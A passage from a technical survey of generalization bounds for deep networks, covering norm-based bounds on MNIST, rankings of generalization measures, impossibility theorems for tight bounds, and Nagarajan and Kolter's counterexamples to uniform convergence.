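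Both bounds multiply the product of spectral norms by a distance factor and divide the result by γ√n. If the numerator grows as $n^a$, the bound changes as $n^{a-1/2}$ and falls only if a is below 1/2. Here the product of norms alone has an exponent of 1. The distance factor grows more slowly than the distance, because the bounds divide each layer's distance by its spectral norm. If a product of five norms grows as n, the typical norm grows as $n^{0.2}$. Dividing a distance that grows as $n^{0.4}$ by that norm leaves about $n^{0.2}$ for the distance factor. The bound's exponent is then 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, close to the measured 0.68.

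Depth makes this growth much worse. For a linear model with orthogonal inputs of length 1, the shortest w with yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every example has length √n, which cancels the factor 1/√n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows. In the five-layer network, the typical layer's norm grows much more slowly than √n, but the bound multiplies all five layers' norms together.

Noise in SGD also seems to contribute. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights on the same data in different orders. The distance between the two trained networks grew as fast as the distance from initialisation. The distance between networks trained on independent samples grew in a similar way. Replacing the initial weights with a centre closer to where training ends up therefore would not solve the problem, because any ball that contains both networks has a radius of at least half the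 distance between them.

The table shows how the exponents changed in other experiments from the same paper. A negative exponent means the quantity falls as n grows.

| Change to the main experiment | Exponent of the bounds | Exponent of the test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | −0.43 |
| Width 128 | 0.94 | not given |
| Width 2,000 | 0.79 | not given |
| Median training margin used for γ | 0.48 | −0.43 |
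| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Batch size 32 | −0.23 | −0.44 |

With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell as the training set size n grew, at about half the rate of the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that larger batches help because they make the updates less noisy. With n fixed at 16,384, reducing the batch size lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100. The bounds also tracked the test error better in shallower networks, though with one hidden layer they were still almost constant as n grew.

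Using the median margin for γ slows the growth, but half of the training examples then count as margin errors, which adds 0.5 to the bound. The problem also remains with squared error, where the product of spectral norms grew as $n^{0.315}$ in the larger training sets. Even without the distance factor, this growth would slow the decline of a bound from $n^{-0.5}$ to about $n^{-0.19}$, while the test loss fell as $n^{-0.38}$.

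The distance from initialisation had seemed promising because Nagarajan and Kolter had found in earlier work that it does not grow with width. A network's distance from the origin grows as the square root of its width because of the random initial weights, so quadrupling the width can multiply a product of five Frobenius norms by up to 32. Measuring from the initial weights therefore helps with the trend in width but not with the trend in n. A bound based on counting weights falls as 1/√n but grows with the width.

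### Does the trend depend on the optimiser?

A more recent experiment suggests that the trend in n depends heavily on how the network is trained. Zhang and Louis (*Position*, 2025) trained ResNet-50, a standard deep convolutional network, on 100 to 50,000 small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. They measured the path norm, which for a deep network sums the contributions of all paths from input to output. Many researchers regard it as the best norm-based measure for ReLU networks.

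With SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as n grew, faster than the test error did. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised the path norm to between 100,000 and a million for small n, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as n grew. The test error barely differed between the three settings.

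The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training example. It slowly declined with SGD but kept rising with Adam at the higher learning rate, going from about 0.01 to 1 over the course of training. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps enlarging the network's outputs along directions that barely affect the loss.

These results weaken any claim that norms always grow with n, but norms still can't be the common reason that test error falls. Test error falls with n in all three settings, while the norms fall in one and show no clear trend in another.

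A theorem about linear regression shows how sensitive such trends can be. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form $\ell_r$ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, considered models with more weights than examples, in a fixed ratio, and Gaussian inputs. The learned weights are the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm, the p-th root of the sum of $|w_j|^p$, for some p between 1 and 2. They then measured the same weights with a different norm, $\ell_r$, where r is between 1 and p. Once n is large enough for the true signal to outweigh the many irrelevant weights, the result depends on whether r is above 2(p − 1). If it is, the norm levels off. If it is not, the norm changes as

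$$n^{\frac1r - \frac{1}{2(p-1)}}.$$

For p = 1.75 the threshold is 1.5, so the $\ell_{1.6}$ norm levels off and the $\ell_1$ norm grows as $n^{1/3}$. After division by √n, the $\ell_{1.6}$ norm falls as $n^{-1/2}$ and the $\ell_1$ norm only as $n^{-1/6}$, although both are norms of the same predictor. The optimiser may determine which kind of interpolator a deep network resembles, which would explain the reversals in ResNet-50, but Zhang and Louis offer this only as an analogy. In the linear theorem, the norm's growth exponent in this regime stays below 1/2 for every p below 2, so a bound may fall slowly but does not rise, whereas it did rise for the deep networks on MNIST.

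### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested how well more than 40 measures could help a practitioner tell which of several trained networks has the smallest gap. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three values of each of these seven settings gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, and with repeats and a second data set of house numbers (SVHN) they trained over 10,000. They stopped every run at the same low cross-entropy loss, because otherwise the training loss alone would help to predict the gap.

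Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's τ. A pair of networks counts +1 if the measure and the generalisation gap rank them in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite, and τ is the average over all pairs. A measure can score well on τ by tracking a single setting. One that captured only depth, and ordered networks of equal depth at random, would have a τ of 0.36. They therefore also computed a score Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in one setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth measure has a Ψ of 0.11.

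| Measure | τ, all pairs | Ψ | Only depth varies | Only width varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.17 |
| Sharpness, scaled by weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

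Ignoring ties, the spectral bound, which resembles that of Bartlett and colleagues, put 77 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. It did worst on depth, where the deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps but every extra layer adds another factor to the product of norms. Several norms also ranked networks poorly when dropout varied, since more dropout tended to shrink the gap while the norms grew. The distance from initialisation ranked networks in the wrong order even when they were trained without weight decay, so weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, does not explain its failure.

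The path norm did much better, ranking about 69 per cent of pairs correctly. The best measure in the table was sharpness, which depends on how far the weights can change before the training error reaches 10 per cent. The norms in the best-known bounds for deep networks therefore failed, but not all norms did.

The spectral bound was the most informative of the norm-based measures by a test that ignores direction, although it usually ranked pairs in the wrong order. Reversing its order would give the right answer for 77 per cent of pairs, but the theory provides no reason to do so, because the theorem allows a larger gap when the norms are larger. Most of the information came from depth, which is known from the architecture without computing any norm.

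### Why a good average can hide failure

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging in Ψ, arguing that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its weakest part. Suppose a measure ranks networks correctly in nine comparisons out of ten, and the tenth is a change in depth from four layers to five, which it always gets wrong. Ψ is then 0.8, even though the measure is worse than chance for choosing between four and five layers.

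One study tested 24 measures of generalization on CIFAR-10 and SVHN in more than 1.6 million comparisons. Each environment was a pair of settings that differed only in learning rate, width, depth, data set or number of training examples. Ten networks were trained with different random seeds for each setting, which gave 100 pairs of networks per environment. The study computed how often each measure put a pair in the wrong order, excluding pairs whose generalization gaps were too close to distinguish from noise. Every measure was always wrong in at least one environment. One PAC-Bayes measure predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five.

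Most measures did predict that the gap shrinks as n grows. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms increased instead, mainly in networks of depth 2 and width 8. These results on the trend in n are less unfavorable to the bounds than Nagarajan and Kolter's, but the two studies used different networks and training settings, and the results with a batch size of 32 show how much the settings matter.

The study provides little evidence about width, because changing the width hardly changed the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 width environments had differences large enough to count. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out the small, noisy differences, so their figures for width are also weak evidence. Even a nearly perfect measure, the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, scored only 0.36 on width when they used it to rank networks.

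Rejecting a bound because it fails completely in one of thousands of environments is a severe standard, and the same paper gives a reason not to apply it to every possible change. Doubling an SVM's weights after training doubles the norm but leaves the test error unchanged. The norm can therefore track the test error of SVMs trained in the usual way without causing it, and a bound that uses the norm may explain the error of those SVMs even though it fails after rescaling.

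### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the warning about averages. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of score to three convolutional architectures, on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on corrupted or perturbed ones. In one architecture tested on corrupted images, many measures did no better than chance when the learning rate changed but were fairly reliable when the weight decay changed. This differs in detail from the results of Dziugaite and colleagues, who had found that norm-based measures were more reliable than others when the learning rate changed. Results for norms and margins as a group were mixed.

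Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to try to pick the network with the smallest gap on the altered images. They scored each choice from 0 for the best available network to 1 for the worst. Choosing by a sharpness measure scored 0.13, by accuracy on held-out ordinary images 0.18, and at random 0.39. This problem is harder than the one the theorems address, because they assume that training and test images come from the same distribution.

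Zhang and Louis measured how much each quantity varies among networks with nearly the same test error, after subtracting the variation caused by random seeds. Path norms, spectral distances and standard PAC-Bayes measures varied a lot, while the number of weights hardly varied. But a stable quantity does not necessarily predict test error. The number of weights is stable because training does not change it, and in the 2019 study its correlation with generalization had the wrong sign.

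They also proved that a weight norm can change without affecting the predictor. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. For such a network, they constructed a schedule with an exponentially growing learning rate and a varying weight decay that produces the same predictor at every step as training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay, but with far larger weights. Any measure that grows with the raw size of the weights is therefore larger under this schedule, although the test error is the same. This is a strong objection to comparing raw norms across training methods, but it has less force against the theorems of Bartlett, Golowich and their colleagues, which concern networks without normalisation layers.

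One reply is that a measure should respond to the optimiser, since different optimisers can find networks that generalise differently. Zhang and Louis accept this but object to large changes in a measure when the test error and predictions stay nearly the same. The path norm of ResNet-50 changed by about six orders of magnitude between two settings with similar test errors, and it is hard to defend that change as a response to a real difference. Another reply is that better normalisation can repair many measures, but dividing the path norm by the margin did not help here, as the curves were much the same.

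A bound of reasonable size can also rank networks no better than their training error does. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a bound computed from the training set alone had a correlation of 0.79 with test error for classifiers trained on ImageNet, the same to four decimal places as the correlation for training error. A version that used validation data reached 0.99, but validation data already provide a direct measure of the error.

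In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear after much investigation" whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks. They cite several "meaningful negative results", including the studies by Nagarajan and Kolter and by Jiang and colleagues, as well as "some positive indications".

### What no bound of this kind can do

The experiments leave open whether a better norm would succeed. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on every bound computed only from the training set, the learned model and the hypothesis class. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution, which in the terms used here means tight for the learned predictor in all cases.

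The theorem applies to a class with VC dimension d and a training set of at most d/2 examples. Any estimate of the test error must then be wrong by at least about 1/8 for many combinations of algorithm and distribution, even if the training error is zero and some model in the class is perfect.

An example shows why. Take 10,000 equally likely inputs, label each by a coin flip, and draw 5,000 training examples. Because of repeats, about 6,065 of the inputs remain unseen. Consider two algorithms:

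- The lucky algorithm ignores the data and happens to return the true labelling, so its test error is 0.
- The guessing algorithm copies the labels it has seen and flips a coin for every other input, so its test error is about 0.30.

In both cases, the training set is a random sample with random labels, and the returned model matches those labels and assigns random labels elsewhere. The training set and model therefore have the same joint distribution under either algorithm. Any formula that uses only the training set and model has the same distribution of values in both cases, so for one of the algorithms it must be wrong by at least 0.15 at least half the time. The general figure of 1/8 is a little lower because the theorem allows for a sample without repeats.

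An upper bound must hold for the guessing algorithm, so it will typically be at least 0.30 for the lucky algorithm too, even though that algorithm's gap is zero. No choice of norm, margin or constant changes this. The random-label experiments had already ruled out tight bounds that depend only on the architecture and the inputs. This theorem also applies to bounds that use the labels and the trained weights.

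Knowing the training algorithm helps to estimate a model's test error in some cases but not all. If an algorithm returns the same model regardless of the data, its training error is an accurate estimate of its test error. Gastpar and colleagues proved a trade-off for algorithms that learn something. Suppose each input is a string of d bits, and its label is the parity (odd or even) of the number of ones in a hidden subset of those bits. With fewer than d examples, at least two subsets fit the data, and any two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. A learned parity function is therefore either right on every input or wrong on half of them.

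An algorithm may be biased towards some family of these functions and succeed whenever the true function belongs to it. But a function outside the family can produce the same training set, and the algorithm then returns the same model and fails. For a natural group of algorithms with such a bias, every estimate, even one that uses a complete description of the algorithm, misses the true error by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14 on some parity problem. The probability rises to at least 0.32 if the algorithm is deterministic and has at least six examples.

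The theorems leave two ways to obtain a tight bound: specify the distributions for which it is meant to be tight, such as large-margin distributions for SVMs, or assume a property of the algorithm that rules out the trade-off. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every new bound for overparameterised models include one of these two kinds of assumption. They acknowledge that others may dispute which published bounds the theorems cover, or may consider uniform tightness unimportant, since one can check a bound directly on the networks of interest.

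The second objection is serious because people don't label photographs at random, so a bound could be very loose on random labellings and still be accurate for image classifiers. Gastpar and colleagues say their result can "at least partially explain" why the bounds in the 2019 study were not tight, but it does not explain why the spectral bound ranked real networks backwards or why bounds grew with n on MNIST. Those failures come from the particular norms and from how training changes them.

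## What does Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample prove?

In the second half of the same 2019 paper, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed learning problems in which no measure of complexity can make a two-sided uniform convergence bound tight. Gradient descent learns a classifier with almost no test error, yet any such bound must allow a gap close to 1 between training and test error, even if it covers only the classifiers that gradient descent returns. The MNIST experiments had left open whether a better measure would help, because the bounds that grew with n depend on particular weight norms.

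The random-label experiments had left open whether models trained on correctly labelled data form a much simpler class. The counterexample is restricted to that smaller class.

### The smallest class a uniform bound can use

A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small fraction δ of samples. One can therefore state it in two steps: choose a set $\mathcal S_\delta$ of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, then require training and test error to be close for every model in the class on every sample in the set. Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as this allows. Let $h_S$ be the model that the algorithm returns on sample S, with its initial weights and the order of the data fixed. The class $H_\delta$ contains $h_S$ for every S in $\mathcal S_\delta$, and no other model. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is then

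$$\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}(n,\delta) = \min_{\mathcal S_\delta}\ \sup_{S \in \mathcal S_\delta}\ \sup_{h \in H_\delta} \big|L(h) - \hat L_S(h)\big|,$$

where $\hat L_S(h)$ is the error of h on the sample S.

If more models were removed, the guarantee would no longer cover every model the algorithm might return. No ordinary uniform bound could be this small, because computing this one requires complete knowledge of the data distribution and the algorithm.

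The definition tests every model in the class on every retained sample, including samples the model was not trained on. Nagarajan and Kolter use an artificial learner to show how this can go wrong. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero. The learner has access to the correct labelling and returns it, except that it gives the wrong label to −x for each training input x. A fresh draw has probability zero of hitting one of these points, so the test error is 0, and so is the training error. But the negated inputs with their correct labels form another sample that is as likely as the original, and the model mislabels every point in it. The algorithm-dependent bound is therefore 1.

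### A linear classifier trained by one gradient step

The main construction replaces the artificial learner with gradient descent on a linear model. Each input x = (x₁, x₂) has K signal dimensions and D noise dimensions, where K is small and D is much larger than n. (In this section D counts dimensions, not layers.) The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is x₁ = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise x₂ does not depend on the label. Its coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32.

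The classifier predicts the sign of h(x) = ⟨w₁, x₁⟩ + ⟨w₂, x₂⟩. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example, with learning rate 1, to increase y·h(x). Each step adds yx to the weights, so after the whole sample they are

$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_{2,i}.$$

The signal weights point in the right direction, and the noise weights are a sum of random vectors unrelated to the task.

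Suppose D = 1,000n. The signal contributes y⟨w₁, x₁⟩ = 4n‖u‖² = 4 to the margin of every input. On a new input, the noise contributes the inner product of two unrelated random vectors, which has mean 0 and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$, or about 1.01. The classifier errs only when this noise falls below −4, nearly four standard deviations below its mean, so the test error is about 0.00004.

A training input has the same signal, but its own noise vector is one of the terms in w₂. That term contributes ‖x₂‖², about 32, so the margin is about 36. The input's "twin" has the same signal and label but the opposite noise, so the same term contributes about −32 and the margin is about −28.

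| Input | Signal | Its own noise in w₂ | Typical margin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.01 |
| Training input | 4 | +32 | 36 | 1.01 |
| Noise-reversed twin | 4 | −32 | −28 | 1.01 |

The classifier is right on every training input and wrong on every twin. An exception would have to fall about 28 standard deviations from the mean, so its probability is negligible at any realistic sample size.

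The ordinary Rademacher margin bound is vacuous here. The squared length of the weights is 4n + 32n, so B is $6\sqrt n$. The inputs have length about $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.66, and a typical training margin is 36. The complexity term is

$$\frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt n} \approx \frac{2 \times 6\sqrt n \times 5.66}{36\sqrt n} \approx 1.9.$$

The sample size cancels, so the term is about 1.9 for every n. The norm of the weights is also their distance from initialisation, and it grows as $n^{0.5}$, much like the distances measured on MNIST. The theorem rules out getting a useful bound by replacing the norm with a finer property of w₂ that distinguishes the learned weights from other vectors of the same length.

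### The theorem and its key step

Theorem 3.1 applies to any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4. If D is at least a constant times n ln(n/δ) and a constant times n ln(1/ε), the generalisation gap of the learned classifier is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and yet

$$\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}(n,\delta) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

For the proof, let S′ be the sample of twins of S. A Gaussian vector and its negative have the same distribution, and the noise does not depend on the labels, so S′ has the same distribution as S. Considered on its own, S′ is an ordinary training sample, even though it is constructed from S.

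No choice of $\mathcal S_\delta$ makes the bound small when δ = 0.05. A random sample S falls outside the set with probability at most 0.05, and so does its twin S′, which has the same distribution. At least 90 per cent of samples are therefore in the set together with their twins. For any such S, the classifier $h_S$ belongs to $H_\delta$ and S′ belongs to $\mathcal S_\delta$, so the bound is at least the difference between the test error of $h_S$, which is 0.00004, and its error on S′, which is 1. That difference is 0.99996.

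Removing at least one sample from every pair would require discarding about half of all samples. A uniform bound excludes the same set of samples for every classifier in the class, so one can't discard a different 5 per cent for each classifier.

The general proof has to allow for two more failures. The learned classifier might have an unusually high gap, with probability at most δ, or it might classify some twin correctly, with probability at most 2δ/3. Adding the two exclusions brings the total probability to at most 11δ/3. At δ = 1/4 this bound is 11/12, which is less than 1, so some suitable pair always remains.

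The same symmetry gives the Rademacher complexity of the class. Given a typical sample and any signs σᵢ, we can multiply the noise of the i-th example by σᵢyᵢ and keep its signal and label. This gives another sample with the same distribution, and training on it gives noise weights Σσᵢx₂,ᵢ. The trained classifier's scores on the original inputs are about 4yᵢ + 32σᵢ, so it predicts σᵢ for each one. So for any pattern of signs, there is a correctly labelled sample on which gradient descent returns a classifier that matches the pattern. The class of all such classifiers has a complexity of essentially 1, although each has a test error of about 0.00004.

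Excluding 5 per cent of samples can lower the average complexity only to 0.9, so the standard Rademacher bound remains nearly vacuous. The bound is tight for the class in this example but more than 20,000 times too large for the learned predictor.

### Which kinds of bound does the theorem cover?

Margin bounds replace the 0–1 loss with a ramp loss, and the theorem's lower bound of 1 − ε still holds for ramps of width γ up to 1. A wider ramp helps a little. In the worked example with γ = 8, the training loss is 0, the average loss on fresh inputs is 0.5 and the loss on the twins is 1, so the two-sided deviation is only about 0.5. A ramp narrower than 8 increases the gap between the loss on the twins and the loss on fresh inputs, while a wider one raises the loss on fresh inputs above 0.5. Nagarajan and Kolter prove in general that no choice of γ brings the resulting guarantee below one half.

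A bound that gives each model its own value, such as one that depends on the final weights, does no better. Training on nearly any sample produces a classifier that fails on that sample's twin, so under the two-sided definition, a valid bound must be large for typical classifiers, not just for a few unusual ones.

PAC-Bayes bounds need a separate argument because authors usually state them in one direction. The underlying inequality limits a divergence between the average training error and the average test error of a randomly perturbed model. This divergence is large whenever the two errors are far apart, whichever is larger. Nagarajan and Kolter examined two standard ways of converting this guarantee into a bound for a single, unperturbed model. They show that, with one method, the resulting bound in the linear example must be at least about $e^{-3/2}$, or 0.22, when ε is small and δ is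 below 1/12. The other method has a similar limitation. A bound of 0.22 is not vacuous in the sense used here, but it is thousands of times the error in the worked example. The argument does not apply to a PAC-Bayes guarantee for the randomly perturbed model itself.

The theorem is consistent with a classical result of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, by which a class of binary classifiers is learnable exactly when it satisfies uniform convergence. There, "learnable" means that some algorithm comes close to the best classifier in the class on every distribution, whereas in the counterexample the algorithm has to succeed on only one. Nagarajan and Kolter sketch why the class $H_\delta$ is not learnable in the stronger sense. They take n points from the original distribution, reverse their labels, and form a new distribution that puts half its probability on these points and half on the original distribution.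 Some classifier in the class fits this mixture almost perfectly, but a learner with n examples misses at least a quarter of the reversed points and must guess their labels. Its error is at least about 1/16, however large n is.

### How special is the linear example?

The theorem supplies a difficult distribution for each n, but it does not supply one distribution that stays difficult as n grows. The distribution depends on n because the signal has length $2/\sqrt n$ and the noise has at least several times n dimensions. Suppose we build the example for 10,000 training points, with D equal to 10 million, and then draw 160,000 points from the same distribution. The signal now contributes 64 to every margin, while a training point's own noise still contributes 32. A twin has a margin of about 32, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the classifier gets essentially all the twins right. The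 pairs used in the proof therefore no longer show that uniform convergence fails, although this does not prove that it works at the larger sample size.

If the signal instead shrinks as n grows and D stays fixed, the test error rises with more data. With D at 10 million, it rises from 0.00004 at n = 10,000 to about 0.11 at n = 100,000. Nagarajan and Kolter call this "a minor artefact" of their simplifications. They suggest spreading the signal around its two centres, so that the classifier must estimate the right direction from the data. This adds an error of order $\sqrt{K/n}$. If D grows fast enough, this term dominates and the total error falls with n.

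A linear classifier is a useful test case because it is simple, and one would expect uniform convergence to have more trouble with complicated models. It is also relevant to neural networks because, under some conditions, very wide networks behave like linear models on a large set of random features. But Nagarajan and Kolter's construction does not imitate such a network, so they also looked for the same failure in neural networks.

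### Two spheres and a ReLU network

In the second example, one class is spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. The data has no separate noise dimensions. The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. Nagarajan and Kolter trained it on 4,096 to 65,536 examples, using SGD with a batch size of 64 and the same learning rate and stopping rule as on MNIST.

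The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$, so sixteen times as much data cut it to about a quarter. To build the bad sample, Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point along its ray from the centre to the other sphere and reversed its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. If the two classes are equally common, the moved sample has the same distribution as the original, and the argument about pairs applies again. Here they observed the misclassification in an experiment but did not prove it.

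A moved point is only 0.1 away from its original. Two independent points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions are typically about 1.4 apart, so a fresh input is almost never close to a training point. The learned boundary usually runs correctly between the spheres near fresh inputs, but pictures of it show that it bulges around training points far enough to misclassify the nearest point of the opposite class.

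Researchers already knew this data set from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues showed that small changes to test points on the spheres could produce errors. Nagarajan and Kolter explain why that was not enough to show that uniform convergence fails. The changes could go in any direction, whereas their argument needs errors tied to the training points, and the altered points must together form a typical sample.

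The failure also depends on the settings. With an outer radius of 2, SGD learned to classify both the test data and the moved points perfectly. The failure becomes less complete if the training set is too large for the network's width and input dimension. Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally, without proof, that a bound used in practice could still fail at radius 2, because it must hold for many possible distributions. The boundary may have smaller bulges, and two spheres close enough together to fit inside these bulges would give a bad sample from a different distribution.

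### Why do the moved points fail?

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, proved that the failure occurs in infinitely wide ReLU networks. They traced it to the output bias, a constant added to the network's final output and the only bias in their networks. Along any ray from the centre, the network's output is a constant s plus a term proportional to the radius. The value of s depends on the training data and on the size of the output bias at initialisation.

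With s = 5 and radii 1 and 1.1, the output on a typical ray might be 5 − 4.76r, which is 0.24 on the inner sphere and −0.24 on the outer one, so both signs are right. Training with squared error then raises the output at an inner training point to its target of +1. On that ray the output becomes 5 − 4r, which is 0.6 at the moved point on the outer sphere, where it should be negative. The signs on a typical ray remain correct.

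The same calculation works for any s. Moved points that started on the outer sphere are classified correctly when s exceeds 10, and those that started on the inner sphere when s exceeds 11. If the classes are equally common, accuracy on the bad sample jumps from 0 to one half at s = 10 and to 1 at s = 11. With an outer radius of 2, the thresholds fall to 1 and 2, which may explain why Nagarajan and Kolter saw no failure at that radius.

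Bachmann and colleagues found that s grows with the number of training examples. An approximation based on the average kernel gives s a limit of 21 for radii 1 and 1.1, so the failure should disappear with enough data. Starting with a larger output bias also raises s and can remove the failure without more data. Experiments on 100-dimensional spheres showed the predicted jumps, and a finite network with two hidden layers of width 1,000 behaved the same way. They conclude that the problem arises because only the radius matters in this data set, while the network relies mostly on angles, and that it "does not translate to other datasets directly".

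This is good evidence that the sphere experiment depends on a peculiarity of its data. It does not affect the linear theorem, where the bad sample reverses the noise and the output bias plays no part. The remedy also changes the network, so it does not explain why the original network generalised despite failing on the moved points.

Nagarajan and Kolter have a third example, for which they derive the trained network exactly. It is an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which gradient descent trains only the output weights. After one step per example, its output on an input z is

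$$h(z) = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i \exp\left(\left\|\frac{z + x_i}{2}\right\|^2\right).$$

Each training point adds its label to the output at z, with a weight that grows quickly as z gets closer to it in direction. The inputs have D signal coordinates, given by yu with ‖u‖² = D/4, and D noise coordinates of variance 1. For a fresh input, the exponent in the weight is about 3D/4 for training points of the same class and D/2 for those of the other class, so the input is classified correctly. The bad sample reverses the signal and label of each training point but keeps its noise. The exponent is about D between a reversed point and its original, and at most about 3D/4 between the reversed point and any other training point. Once $e^{D/4}$ is well above n, the original outweighs all the other training points combined, and the reversed point is misclassified because its label is the opposite of the original's.

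For 10,000 examples, D has to be well above 37 but can be far below n. The failure therefore does not require high-dimensional inputs, provided the network has enough features. The network is still unusual, because its hidden weights are frozen and nobody uses its activation function for image classification.

### The conjecture about deep networks

From these examples, Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD gives large networks a decision boundary that is simple at a large scale but has many small irregularities near the training data. The simple part would account for the low test error, and the irregularities would make uniform convergence fail. In a network wide enough to act as a linear model on random features, the weights would split into w₁ + w₂, as in the linear example, where w₁ would determine the output on most inputs and w₂ would consist of accidental patterns from the training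 set.

Setting w₂ to zero in the linear example leaves a classifier with only K weights, for which ordinary bounds work well. But these bounds apply to the simplified classifier, not the one that training produced. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that other researchers' strong bounds for compressed or randomly perturbed networks may work by suppressing w₂. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) uses a similar idea to reply to them, with a simpler surrogate model whose error stays close to that of the trained one.

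Bachmann and colleagues found some evidence against the simplest version of the split. They divided their infinitely wide networks into the components that the kernel naturally provides and kept only the one most closely aligned with the labels. This component classified the training and test data perfectly but still failed on the moved points when the sample was small. Other components and combinations did no better, so this split did not separate a clean part from a noisy part. A different split might still work.

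The MNIST networks also differ from the linear classifier in their margins. In the linear example, training points have margins of about 36 and fresh points have margins of about 4. On MNIST, the difference between the average training and test margins fell roughly as $n^{-0.33}$ and was much smaller than 10, the margin required of 99 per cent of the training examples. The sphere network was between the two, with a difference that fell more slowly than on MNIST. Nagarajan and Kolter's proof does not require a large difference in margins, so these measurements don't refute the conjecture, but they do show that the linear example exaggerates how much a real network's margins differ between training and fresh data.

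The failure of uniform convergence for deep networks in general remains a conjecture. Testing it on photographs would require a way to turn a training set into another equally plausible training set that the network gets wrong. Symmetry provides such a transformation for Gaussian noise and for spheres, but Nagarajan and Kolter give none for MNIST. The growth of norm-based bounds on MNIST is compatible with the conjecture, but a poor choice of norm would also produce it. Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

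### An error in the harmless direction

The large discrepancy in all these examples comes from a classifier that does well on fresh data but badly on one particular sample. People who rely on a trained model worry about the opposite case, where it does well on the training sample but badly on fresh data. The classifier was also not trained on the bad sample. Anyone who drew the twin sample S′ would train on it and get a different classifier, $h_{S'}$, which classifies all of S′ correctly.

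A one-sided bound would not be affected by this discrepancy. Every classifier in the worked linear class has a test error of about 0.00004, so its test error can exceed its error on any sample by at most that amount. Uniform convergence therefore holds in the useful direction for this class, even though the two-sided version fails. But we can only know this if we already know that all the classifiers have a low test error, which is what the bound was supposed to establish.

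Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to "hypothetical" one-sided bounds, but they think the existing tools are difficult to make purely one-sided. Rademacher complexity illustrates the difficulty because its random signs are symmetric, so harmless failures raise it as much as harmful ones. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) later extended the negative result to one-sided bounds by requiring the same bound to work for a whole family of distributions.

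## Can one-sided bounds, surrogate predictors or smaller classes avoid the counterexample?

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem applies to two-sided bounds over a fixed class that contains the trained model. A bound might therefore avoid the counterexample if it is one-sided, if its class depends on the sample, or if it applies to a simpler model close to the trained one.

### What a one-sided bound has to assume

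A one-sided bound holds trivially in the linear counterexample. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) points out that, in general, one-sided uniform convergence always follows from consistency, meaning test error approaches the best possible value as n grows. The paper calls the remaining question "essentially one of viewpoint", since one can prove the uniform bound first or deduce it from the low test error. A one-sided bound therefore explains low test error only if one can choose its class without already knowing which models are good.

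Glasgow and colleagues formalize this by fixing a family of distributions and requiring a single class H for all of them. For each distribution, H must contain the trained model with probability at least 3/4, and the bound must hold on H with probability at least 3/4.

Their linear problem is Nagarajan and Kolter's with the signal rescaled to length 1. Each input is yμ + ξ, where μ is a unit vector, y is the label and ξ is noise in D other dimensions with standard deviation s in each. The family contains one distribution for every direction μ. The signal-to-noise measure is

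$$\kappa = \frac{n}{D s^2},$$

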